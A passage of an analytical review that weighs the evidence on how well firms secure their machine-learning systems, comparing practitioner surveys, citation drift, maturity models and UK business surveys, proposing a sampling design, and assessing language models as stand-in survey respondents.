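| Internet scans | Servers behind a firewall or login | Too badly protected |
| Public model files and code | Private models and production systems | Unknown |
| Vendors' disclosure policies | Unpublished practice; smaller vendors | Too badly protected in the first case, too well in the second |
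| Incident databases | Attacks that nobody noticed or disclosed | Too well protected |
| Audits and penetration tests | Firms that did not commission one | Unknown |

Scans and Mink and colleagues' interviews with freelancers select systems and people in completely different ways. But both probably make protection look worse than it is, since scans miss protected servers and freelancers may not know about a client's defences. Their agreement that protection is weak would be more convincing if one of them tended to overstate protection. The 2020 interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues and Gartner's lists both over-represent more advanced or established organisations. The gaps found there are therefore harder to attribute to studying only the weakest firms, though the interviews may have attracted organisations that wanted help.

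The sources also have to address the same claim. A vendor without a reporting channel, an organisation without the right security tools and an owner who leaves a server open to the internet have different problems, and a firm can have any one without the others. Gaps in ML security are very likely widespread, since researchers keep finding them in different places, but the findings cannot be averaged into a percentage of firms that fail to protect their models.

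## Do the studies agree, and do their findings stay valid?

The practitioner studies agree that few organisations use defences against adversarial machine learning, and that practitioners worry more about conventional security. Where the studies seem to disagree, they mostly measured different things. Their findings about particular attacks quickly became outdated, because the older studies predate the widespread use of language models. Later writers often repeat the results without saying who took part.

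### Points of agreement

Siva Kumar et al. and Mink et al. studied very different people, and both found hardly any defences. In a survey of 139 practitioners, Grosse et al. asked why each attack was relevant or irrelevant, and few of the free-text answers mentioned a defence. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning or evasion was that outsiders could not get at the data, which respondents gave 14 times for poisoning and 11 times for evasion. They mentioned a defence only five times for poisoning and four times for evasion. The poisoning count excludes five respondents who relied on a person checking the data.

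The evidence on conventional security is less clear. When Grosse and colleagues asked for the most pressing security challenges, they counted 35 mentions of conventional problems (such as access control) and 21 of AML. Another 52 mentions concerned data, and 28 of these were as vague as "data leak" or "data security". If all 28 had meant attacks through a model, AML would lead by 49 to 35. That seems unlikely, and one respondent wrote that traditional attacks were still the most prevalent, but the size of the gap depends on how one reads the vague answers.

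The studies also agree on company size. Boenisch and colleagues found no significant relation between size and awareness, and Grosse and colleagues found none between size and the number of security measures. These results are weak evidence that size is irrelevant. Boenisch and colleagues divided 83 people into nine size groups, so they could have detected only a large difference.

### Apparent disagreements

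Siva Kumar and colleagues reported that practitioners see adversarial machine learning as "futuristic", but Grosse and colleagues could not confirm this. Attitudes may have changed between the two studies, though different samples or questions could also explain the contrast.

The mix of industries cannot explain why participants in the 2020 study were more inclined than those in the later survey to call adversarial machine learning (AML) futuristic. More of the 2020 sample came from cybersecurity organisations, whose staff should have been less inclined to say so. Recruitment could explain more of the difference, because the later survey recruited through a community for an AML tool, which brought in knowledgeable people.

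The difference in questions may by itself explain why the survey and the earlier interviews seem to disagree. Grosse and colleagues do not report asking whether AML belonged to the future. Their closest question was about the risk of an attack in the next 12 months, which about half of the respondents rated as low or very low. Someone who considers AML futuristic would also rate that risk as low, so the survey hardly contradicts the interviews.

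Grosse and colleagues also could not confirm that people who develop ML are more aware of attacks than people who only apply it. Boenisch and colleagues had counted respondents as developers if they built custom applications or wrote ML tools from scratch. Their test statistic implies that a randomly chosen developer would score higher on awareness than a randomly chosen non-developer about 66 per cent of the time.

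The later survey instead compared technical with non-technical roles. A data scientist who only applies existing libraries would probably count as technical there, but as a non-developer in the earlier study. Grosse and colleagues report 48 technical and 91 non-technical respondents, but they probably swapped the two numbers, because ML engineers, ML researchers and data scientists alone add up to about 90.

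The two studies also measured different outcomes. Boenisch and colleagues scored familiarity with attacks and defences, including some for privacy and general security, while Grosse and colleagues asked how relevant particular attacks were. In Boenisch and colleagues' sample, the correlation between awareness and the importance people attached to securing their models was only 0.07, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.14 to 0.28. However, 65 per cent called security important or very important, perhaps because the introduction had told them the survey's topic, and a real link is harder to detect when most answers are similar. Developers may well know more about attacks without worrying more about them, in which case both studies are right.

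A third contrast has a similar explanation, since the two studies covered different threats. According to Grosse and colleagues, Mirsky and others interviewed 22 organisations and expected "offensive AI" to appear within 12 months, but the survey of 139 practitioners did not support this. Offensive AI includes attackers' own use of AI, while the survey asked only about attacks on AI systems.

### Why agreement can mislead

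Studies that attract the same kind of volunteer can agree and all be wrong. Five large surveys with the same self-selection bias would report about the same figure, but their agreement would show only that the method gives repeatable results.

The practitioner studies all rely on volunteers, and two of them also depend on the results of an earlier one. Grosse and colleagues built their questionnaire around the six attacks that ranked highest in the 2020 interviews, and Bieringer and colleagues used the same ranking to choose the attacks they showed to interviewees. An attack that the 28 organisations interviewed in 2020 had overlooked therefore could not come first in the later survey. Grosse and colleagues confirm that practitioners fear poisoning most, but only among attacks that the earlier interviews had selected.

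Kathrin Grosse and Lukas Bieringer worked on three of the seven studies and recruited partly through their own networks each time, so some people may have taken part in more than one of them. Nobody can check this in anonymous surveys.

The finding that few defences are in use has better support. The organisations in the 2020 study and the freelancers whom Mink and colleagues interviewed had different reasons to take part, so a shared bias is less likely to explain why the two studies agree.

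### From fieldwork to citation

Boenisch and colleagues published their results less than a year after their survey closed in October 2020. Bieringer and colleagues published theirs in August 2022, three years after the stated interview dates or two years after the more likely ones. Their use of the 2020 ranking is another sign that they did not hold the interviews in 2019. Some respondents to the survey by Kakkad and colleagues answered about three years before the results were published.

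Citations add to the delay between the interviews and the reader. Kakkad and colleagues summarize the 2020 study, which they present as an inspiration for their own. A reader who relies on that summary in 2026 is relying on interviews at least six years old.

The older questionnaires cover the attacks that researchers knew at the time. Boenisch and colleagues asked about poisoning, evasion, model inversion and impersonation, in which an attacker's input passes for someone else's. Bieringer and colleagues included rarer attacks, such as sponge attacks, which make a model waste energy. Neither study asked about prompt injection. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after the fieldwork for both studies. AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks with software tools, spread later. Low concern in these surveys therefore doesn't show how worried practitioners are about the systems many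 of them now build.

Explanations seem to stay valid longer than rankings of attacks. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents. The developers hesitated to adopt protections that conflicted with deadlines, reduced the product's value or fell outside what they saw as their responsibilities. Mink and colleagues had found much the same among freelancers who built older kinds of models. This agreement is fairly convincing because the people and the technology were so different.

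The old figures on defences apply less well to agents. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026. Sixteen let people limit what the agent can reach, 15 ask for approval while the agent is working, and 14 let people specify rules for it. None used either of the two categories of defence that academics study most. The gap between research and practice therefore remains wide, even though most of these products have some protection.

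These counts of products do not show how many firms are protected, because a firm may choose loose limits or its staff may approve every request without reading it.

### Interviews about language models and agents

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 found better ways to get accurate accounts from participants, but they still mostly interviewed people who were easy to reach.

One improvement is to base the interview on actual work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners about red teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The researchers first read the participants' published papers and dataset descriptions, so that participants would be less likely to idealise their work. This works best for published projects, but much red teaming in industry is confidential. Lee and colleagues asked each developer to choose one risk that their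 team had tried to reduce, then draw its causes, its consequences and the controls against each. These drawings give more detail than a ticked box for "mitigations", but nobody checked them against the products.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) interviewed developers about security and then asked them to program with an AI assistant while thinking aloud. This lets researchers compare what people say with what they do. But the interview may have made participants more careful than usual, and a task in a study may differ from work on an employer's product.

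Follow-up questions can also resolve vague answers. For *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering* (2026), researchers interviewed 20 people about this standard way of connecting language models to tools and data. The interviews lasted 90 to 120 minutes each and included questions about leaks and attacks. The researchers spoke to ten participants again to clarify their answers. Grosse and colleagues could not do this with the nine missing or vague incident descriptions in their anonymous survey. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of building agents for software development, researchers asked participants to check their interpretations. This can correct a researcher's misunderstanding, but not a participant's mistaken belief about their own system.

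Some of the newer work was also published much faster. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit AI agents to do, appeared in October 2026, after interviews held from June to August. It reports that few new codes emerged after the twelfth of 18 interviews, and none in the last two. The team studying software agents held 20 interviews across 12 organisations and also stopped after two without major new findings. Readers can at least check these claims of saturation, but two interviews without anything new are an even weaker test than the seven that Bieringer and colleagues held.

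Recruitment has improved less. *Let the Agent Do It?* recruited through its researchers' professional network, though it sought variety in roles and countries and held interviews in English, Portuguese and Chinese. *Organization Matters* (2025) widens the geographic range with 17 people who do red teaming in China, but at least five were university researchers. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) interviewed 25 people who monitor organisations for cyberattacks, compared with 6 to 21 participants in the earlier interview studies it lists. It accepted only people who had used language models, so its sample cannot be used to estimate how many security teams avoid these models.

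Lee and colleagues' sample is the largest of these, but everyone in it worked at IBM. Unlike many firms, IBM had an AI ethics board and its own governance software. Only developers who had already addressed agent risks could take part, so the study cannot show how many developers ignore those risks. An internal committee barred the researchers from recording age or gender, so readers cannot compare the participants with other developers on either. Of the 35 participants, 19 raised inaccurate models as a risk and 10 raised attacks on the tools and data an agent can reach. These counts are useful for comparing concerns within the group, but they describe developers at a single company.

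For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) also recruited through their own networks, finding 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Thirteen said that firms were rushing to adopt AI without properly considering the risks. None was an ML engineer, and the sample included people in marketing and customer support. They may know how quickly their company is adopting AI but are less likely to know how well it defends its models.

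### Threat modelling at a small firm

Threat modelling is a systematic search for possible attacks on a system, usually based on a diagram of its parts and the data that flows between them. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three threat-modelling methods to a system at a small or medium-sized company that uses a language model to read customers' emails and write market reports. They worked from the system's design, so they did not depend on what employees remembered about its defences.

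The researchers compared the results with a list of ten risks for language model applications from OWASP, a software security foundation. One risk did not apply to this system. Of the three methods, one covered three of the remaining nine risks and the other two covered four each. None covered excessive agency, which means giving a model too much power to act, or weaknesses in software and models from outside suppliers. The researchers counted a risk as not covered when the match was unclear, so the methods may be slightly better than these counts suggest.

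Although the method that covered only three risks dates from 2024, it missed prompt injection. It takes its AI-specific threats from traditional adversarial machine learning, including poisoning, evasion and membership inference. Outdated attack lists can therefore affect both researchers' questionnaires and the methods firms use to look for threats.

Seven members of the development team then rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one with its own software, on all seven questions. They had read a report that described each method and showed how many OWASP risks it covered, but they had not used any of the methods, so their ratings may partly repeat the report. Their views on the effort required are predictions, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe the ratings as initial perceptions.

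The comments are more informative than the scores. One team member called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. So at least one person working on a language model product did not know about the best-known type of attack on such products. Mink and colleagues had found the same kind of gap in knowledge of older attacks.

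### How results change in citation

The 2020 study shows how a finding can drift as others cite it:

| Later work | Sample as described | Finding as described |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's article, 2020 | 28 businesses | 25 lacked the right tools |
| Boenisch and colleagues, 2021 | 28 organisations, two employees at each | Most companies lack tools or know-how |
| Dark Reading's article | 28 companies | Only three had taken steps to secure their ML |
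| Mink and colleagues, 2023 | Not given in the abstract | Most organisations are insufficiently protected |
| Kakkad and colleagues, 2026 | 28 organisations | Most ML engineers and incident responders lack the skills |

Papers that repeat the finding usually keep the number 28 but often omit the kind of organisation. Neither Boenisch and colleagues nor Kakkad and colleagues mention that only 25 organisations gave a usable answer, or that the sample favoured firms with mature investments in ML. The subject of the finding also changes, from tools to know-how, protection and skills. A reader who saw all five versions could easily mistake them for separate findings.

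Later papers differ on which attacks the 28 organisations feared most. Boenisch and colleagues report that companies considered attacks on privacy particularly dangerous, while Grosse and colleagues name poisoning. Bieringer and colleagues, who cite the study together with the one by Mirsky and others, name model theft and poisoning. The discrepancy comes partly from the original study, whose text stresses privacy although poisoning received the most votes.

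Researchers also leave out details of the sample when they cite work on methods. McCormack and colleagues justify their choice of 15 interviews partly with evidence that over 90 per cent of themes typically appear in the first twelve. That figure matches the one in the 2006 study of sex workers in West Africa, but McCormack and colleagues omit that study's cautions.

Later papers can also overstate a null result when they cite it. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that the many PhD holders in their sample matter little, citing Boenisch and colleagues as having found no correlation between education and awareness. But Boenisch and colleagues found only that the relation was not significant, in a sample where 96 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree.

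Papers that cite Boenisch and colleagues also disagree about the size of their sample. Grosse and colleagues give it as 83 participants, while Kakkad and colleagues refer to interviews with 72. The original paper confirms 83, all of whom filled in an online questionnaire. The source of the 72 is unclear. The nearest figure in the paper is 73, which is both the number of respondents who had a job and the total of the two pilot survey groups. Kakkad and colleagues may use the word "interview" loosely, since they also apply it to their own online survey of 12 people.

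## What would it take to measure the security maturity of the whole industry?

To measure the maturity of ML security across the industry, researchers would need a random sample of firms and a definition of maturity that outsiders can check. Maturity models provide definitions, but the best-known set of scores comes from organisations that chose to take part. Government surveys sample businesses at random but include few technical questions about ML. A study could combine the two approaches, although finding enough firms that run ML would be expensive.

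### How maturity models score organisations

A maturity model is a list of practices with a scale for how far an organisation has adopted them. OWASP publishes the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) for software in general. Under the scoring method in OWASP's *Step 2*, an organisation answers multiple-choice questions about its activities. It then averages the scores within each security practice and adds up the averages, so a high score for one activity can make up for a low score for another.

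OWASP also has a maturity assessment for AI. Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment* lists its domains, which include data management, design and verification. Each has three levels, from ad hoc awareness to processes that the organisation continuously improves. Security Careers Help's *Building Trustworthy AI* explains that an organisation reaches a level only if it can answer yes to every question up to that level. If a domain has two questions at each level and a firm answers yes to all of them except one at level 1, its average is 83 per cent, but under the stricter rule it has not reached level 1. The same answers could therefore make an industry look mature or immature, depending on the scoring rule.

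The results also depend on whether the unit of analysis is the firm or the project. The *AI Security Maturity Model* from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, scores a firm's whole AI security programme in twelve categories rather than scoring individual projects. A bank with a well-defended fraud detector and an undefended chatbot would get one set of scores for both.

Two firms can also get the same score from very different evidence. Under OWASP's *Assessment Guide*, assessors may use questionnaires and interviews, or examine code, configuration, documents and logs. OWASP recommends the detailed, evidence-based assessment only to organisations that need absolute certainty about their scores. That advice is sensible for a firm planning its own improvements, but a researcher comparing firms needs to know whether each score is based on records such as logs or on a manager's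 memory.

The security training company SANS caps some scores in its AI security self-assessment. Organisations that can describe what they do but cannot point to a document, policy or metric may give themselves at most a 2. The cap makes exaggeration harder, but it also lowers the scores of small firms that defend their models well and document little.

### Having a policy, following it, and stopping attacks

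Suppose a firm has a written policy that limits each customer to 1,000 queries a day per model, to make its models harder to copy. Its logs might still show that engineers have switched on the limit for only six of its ten models. Even where the limit is on, a thief who opens 50 accounts can send a model 50,000 queries a day, which may be enough to copy it.

If 60 of 100 firms have such a rule, 30 enforce it on every model, and 10 would stop a thief with 50 accounts, the share of firms with query limits is 60, 30 or 10 per cent, depending on what the researcher counts. A firm with no policy may also have some protection, for instance if its cloud provider limits queries by default. Researchers can use a questionnaire to establish whether a policy exists, but they need logs to check that staff follow it and a simulated attack to check that it works.

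Figures on ordinary cyber security show how large such gaps can be. Cyber Essentials is a certificate backed by the UK government that covers five basic areas, such as firewalls and software updates. The country's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked about it in a survey of businesses, DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026):

| | All businesses | Large businesses (250 or more employees) |
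|---|---|---|
| Report controls in all five areas | 24% | 70% |
| Say they adhere to Cyber Essentials | 5% | 35% |
| Say they adhere to Cyber Essentials Plus, which includes an external technical assessment | 2% | 12% |

Seventy per cent of large businesses say they have the basic controls, but only 12 per cent say they adhere to a standard that requires an outsider to test them. The others may well have working controls, since a firm can be secure without applying for a certificate, and only 17 per cent of businesses had heard of the scheme. Even the bottom row depends on respondents' knowledge. Eighteen per cent did not know whether their business adhered to either version or to ISO 27001, an international standard, although the interviewers had asked for the person most responsible for cyber security.

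### Who takes part in BSIMM

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) includes a large set of scores from real assessments, but it covers software security in general. Black Duck (2026), the security company behind it, based the latest edition on assessments of 111 organisations and announced that AI was now reshaping security priorities more than anything else.

These organisations are not a random sample. Black Duck's *BSIMM maturity model* advertises the assessment to security leaders as a way to compare their organisation with more than 100 others, so the participants presumably care more about software security than most. They also tend to be very large. Digital IT News' *Black Duck’s BSIMM15 Shows How Companies Tackle AI and Supply Chain Risks* reports that the previous edition covered 121 organisations with 270,000 developers, an average of over 2,200 each. By comparison, 81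 per cent of UK businesses with employees have fewer than ten.

A change in participants can also look like a trend. Suppose 60 of the 121 organisations in one edition test their models against attack. Before the next edition, 20 of the other 61 leave and 10 new organisations that test their models join, bringing the total to 111. The share that test rises from 50 to 63 per cent, although no organisation has changed its practice.

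Surveys of senior leaders are even harder to relate to a population of firms. The World Economic Forum's 2026 survey had 804 respondents in 92 countries, including executives, academics and public officials. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* reports that nearly twice as many respondents as a year earlier had processes to gauge the security of AI tools. That may reflect a real improvement, but it does not show that the number of firms with such processes nearly doubled, because some respondents did not work for firms.

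### Random samples of British businesses

DSIT's Breaches Survey comes much closer to representing ordinary firms. The research company Ipsos drew businesses at random from Market Location, a commercial database. Ipsos used the official business register until 2022, then switched to improve the quality of the sample and its telephone numbers. The survey leaves out sole traders, most public bodies and businesses with no IT.

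Interviewers called each business at least seven times unless they got an interview, a refusal or a reason to rule it out. Between August and December 2025 they worked through 29,240 records and completed interviews for 2,112 of them, or 7 per cent. Adjusted for unusable numbers and ineligible firms, the response rate was 13 per cent, compared with 27 per cent in the last survey before the pandemic.

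With a response rate this low, self-selection could be substantial. DSIT points out that response rates are often poorly correlated with nonresponse bias, and it weights the answers by firm size, sector and region, though this may remove only part of the bias. But unlike most organisers of the practitioner surveys, Ipsos knows how many firms it approached and what happened to each.

In the survey, 21 per cent of businesses had adopted AI tools, and another 10 per cent were adopting or actively considering them. Of this combined group, 24 per cent had cyber security practices to manage the risks of AI, 38 per cent planned to introduce them within a year, and 31 per cent had no plans to. For the true share with such practices to be half, businesses without them would have to have been 3.2 times as likely to answer the survey as businesses with them. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence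 that most British businesses using, adopting or considering AI have no security practices specific to it.

An earlier survey seems to show better protection. In early 2024, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) asked 239 businesses that used AI whether they had specific security practices for it. Forty per cent said yes, 47 per cent said no and 13 per cent were unsure.

The later figure of 24 per cent includes businesses that were only considering AI, so the drop from 40 per cent in under two years does not show that protection fell. In the later survey, businesses with AI security practices make up about 7.4 per cent of all businesses (24 per cent of 31 per cent). If all of them already used AI, 35 per cent of AI users would have such practices, close to the earlier result, but the share would be lower if some did not use AI yet.

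The two surveys also differ in how they chose businesses from the same database:

| | AI Cyber Security Survey | Breaches Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | January to February 2024 | August to December 2025 |
| Businesses interviewed | 350 that used AI or planned to | 2,112 of all kinds |
| Share of businesses approached that took part | 3% | 7% |
| Sectors | 50 interviews in each of seven groups | All private sectors |
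| Weighting | None | Size, sector and region |
| Micro businesses (1 to 9 employees) with a formal cyber security policy | 60% | 31% |
| Large businesses with a formal cyber security policy | 88% | 89% |

DSIT considered weighting the 2024 survey, but the weights would have been too large for so few interviews, and it warns that the results do not represent the business population. In the last two rows of the table, the surveys have similar results for large businesses, but the share of micro businesses with a policy is almost twice as high in the 2024 survey. Very small firms that use AI, in sectors chosen partly because they use a lot of it, are probably unlike other very small firms, so their figures may be right for AI users but are weak evidence about small businesses in general.

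The government's security surveys from 2012 to 2015 show how much recruitment matters. They used a self-selecting online sample that leaned towards large businesses, and DSIT now advises against comparing them with the later series.

The random samples broadly support the practitioner studies' finding that most organisations lack protection specific to AI. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that 88 per cent of the organisations that gave a usable answer lacked the right tools. In the Breaches Survey, 69 per cent of businesses interested in AI had no AI-specific practices, including those that planned to introduce them. The questions differ too much for the gap between the two figures to measure bias. But the Breaches Survey also found a majority without protection, and its sample did not depend on researchers' contacts or an interest in adversarial machine learning, which makes the general conclusion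 more credible.

### What a telephone interview leaves out

The random samples cover more of the industry but give less technical detail. In the 2024 survey, interviewers asked the 150 businesses that had or planned security practices for AI what these were, and 29 per cent did not know. The most common answers were firewalls for AI (27 per cent) and not sharing personal data with third parties (19 per cent). Testing a model with altered inputs and checking training data for poisoning do not appear among the published categories. The finding that 40 per cent of AI users have specific practices is therefore compatible with hardly any of them defending against AML.

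Many of these businesses also had no model of their own to defend. ChatGPT was the most common product, named by 38 per cent of the AI users. Of the 94 businesses that used machine learning, 21 per cent, or about 20, had developed it in-house. Even if those 20 were a random sample, a percentage estimated from them would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

Survey respondents are often the wrong people to answer technical questions. In the Breaches Survey, micro businesses were typically represented by the owner, chief executive or another senior manager, and only 3 per cent of their respondents had a job specifically in IT. Before the fieldwork, Ipsos tested the new questions on eight organisations and dropped one about AI defence because the answers would have been of limited use and the questionnaire was already long. After a pilot, it also removed the word "pseudonymisation"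 from another question because respondents did not understand it and some interviewers struggled to pronounce it. Respondents would probably also have had trouble understanding a question about membership inference.

Researchers could use a random telephone survey to find firms that run ML, then interview the engineers at those firms to get the technical detail that practitioner studies offer.

### A feasible design for one country

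A study in the UK could define its population as businesses that run at least one ML system they have built, adapted or connected to their own data. This would include a shop whose chatbot can look up customers' orders, but not a shop whose staff only use ChatGPT in a browser. The firm would be the main unit of analysis. For detailed questions, the researcher would ask each firm for a list of its ML systems and pick one at random, so that respondents could not choose their best-maintained project.

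The simplest calculation gives a sample of 385 firms. For a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, a simple random sample needs 1.96² × 0.25/0.05² = 384.2 answers. But if 4 per cent of eligible firms are large, such a sample would contain only about 15 large firms, too few to describe them separately. A stratified sample avoids this, because the researcher divides the population into size groups and decides how many firms to draw from each. If *W* is a group's share of the population and *n* the number of its firms in the sample, then

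margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.25 × sum of *W*²/*n* over all groups)

Nobody knows how firms that run ML are divided by size, so the shares in this example are assumptions:

| Firm size | Assumed share of eligible firms | Interviews | Margin of error for this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (1 to 9 employees) | 60% | 200 | 6.9 points |
| Small (10 to 49) | 25% | 110 | 9.3 points |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 11% | 80 | 11.0 points |
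| Large (250 or more) | 4% | 80 | 11.0 points |
| All firms | 100% | 470 | 4.9 points |

The extra interviews with large firms raise the total from 385 to 470. Weighting by sector and region would raise it further. In the Breaches Survey, all the weights together reduced 2,112 interviews to an effective sample size of 1,376. With the same proportional loss, a margin of error of 5 points would require about 590 interviews.

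Finding 590 eligible firms would be the most expensive step, because no register lists the businesses that run ML. The 2024 survey called 10,924 businesses to reach about 20 that had developed machine learning in-house, or about one in 550. The definition proposed here is broader, but if one in ten businesses met it and 7 per cent of those approached took part, the researcher would still need about 82,000 records, nearly three times as many as the Breaches Survey used.

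Adding a screening question to an existing survey would be cheaper. The next wave of the *Cyber security breaches survey*, now run by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, is in the field from August to December 2026. A later wave could ask whether the business runs its own ML system and whether researchers may call back. Assuming again that one in ten businesses is eligible, each wave would find about 210 firms, so three waves would be enough if nearly all of them agreed to a second interview.

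Researchers could also measure change by returning to the same firms each year. DSIT has done this for general cyber security in a survey of larger organisations, and the survey's fifth wave covered 521 businesses in the summer of 2025. If the same firms improve, a change of participants cannot be the reason, although firms that stay in the study may be more conscientious than those that leave.

### Several informants, documents and refusals

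The study would need to interview more than one person per firm, because practitioners are often unaware of what other teams do. The researcher could ask an ML engineer about the model and a security specialist about monitoring and incidents, and ask both a few identical questions. If the two gave opposite answers to a yes-or-no question at 30 of 100 firms, one answer at each of those 30 firms would have to be wrong, so at least 15 per cent of the 200 answers would be wrong.

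Document checks at some of the firms can then correct the results for all of them. Suppose 60 per cent of firms say they have tested their current model with altered inputs. The researcher picks 100 of these firms at random and asks for the test report, and 70 can produce one. The researcher also checks the records of 50 firms that said no and finds that five had run such a test. The corrected share is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46, or 46 per cent instead of 60.

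The correction makes the estimate less precise because the correction is based on only 150 checks. With an effective sample of 385 firms, the margin of error for the corrected figure would be about 7 points, and it would take around 370 checks to bring it back to 5. The researcher would have to report separately the firms that refuse to show anything. Finding out whether the defences work would also require penetration tests at a smaller group of firms.

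The firms that never answer are still the larger danger. The researcher could draw a random sample of them and try much harder to get an answer to a single question, for instance by offering payment or visiting in person. Suppose that 13 per cent of firms take part in the main survey and 46 per cent of these test their models, but only 30 per cent of the firms in the follow-up do. The estimate for all firms is then 0.13 × 46 + 0.87 × 30, or 32 per cent. This is 14 points below the main survey's figure, a difference that matters far more than reducing the margin of error from 7 points to 5, so a limited budget may be better spent on a follow-up than on a bigger main sample.

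### Disclosure and audit laws

Compulsory reporting would avoid the problem of refusals. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose disclosure or audit duties, but only on the largest developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The reports could cover nearly all of this small group without sampling, but they cannot show how well the rest of industry protects its ML. In the UK alone, about 298,000 businesses have adopted AI tools, or 21 per cent of those with employees.

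The reports could still be relevant to many of those businesses. In the 2024 survey, businesses adopted every type of AI most often by buying external software or ready-made systems, so a weakness in one developer's model can affect thousands of customers. But an audit of the developer would not reveal whether a customer had connected the model to confidential files and let anyone query it. Researchers would have to examine the customer's system to find that out.

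### Language models as survey respondents

Some researchers have tried to address the shortage of willing experts by having language models answer in their place. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Gemini. The questions were about security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's systems for attacks.

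In the first test, six professionals filled in a questionnaire about AI in their centres. Each model then answered ten times as each of the six, based on details such as the person's role, sector and experience. The models' answers had little in common with the professionals' answers, and in most cases the overall similarity score was zero. The professionals also disagreed widely with one another, so six of them make a small and noisy benchmark. But the models did not reproduce that disagreement, and tended towards moderate answers and generic best practice.

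In the second test, the models predicted the percentages from an earlier study of 20 practitioners. They scored well on a measure of overall similarity but poorly on a chi-square measure, which heavily penalises errors on rare answers. For example, if 1 per cent of people choose an answer and a model predicts 5 per cent, the penalty is (0.05 − 0.01)²/0.01 = 0.16. The same 4-point error on an answer that 50 per cent choose adds a penalty of only 0.0032. The models had overestimated how common the rare answers were. This would be a serious fault in a survey of ML security, where the attacks and defences of most interest may be rare.

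The third test used the results of eight yearly surveys by SANS between 2017 and 2025. The models' predictions stayed much the same from year to year while practitioners' answers changed. The predictions were no more accurate for years before a model's training ended than for years after it.

Newer models may imitate published surveys better than these did, but a model can only draw on what someone has written down and made available to it. There is usually no public record of whether a particular insurer tested its fraud detector last month, or quietly switched off a query limit because customers complained. A model's answers about such things are guesses based on published material, including the practitioner studies themselves, and may repeat those studies' biases.

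Simulating more respondents does not help, because it reduces only random error. In the second test, repeated runs of the same model gave nearly identical percentages even when they were wrong. Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that language models are useful for trying out questionnaires and suggesting hypotheses, but cannot replace experts. A researcher could use a model to look for ambiguous questions before calling the first firm.
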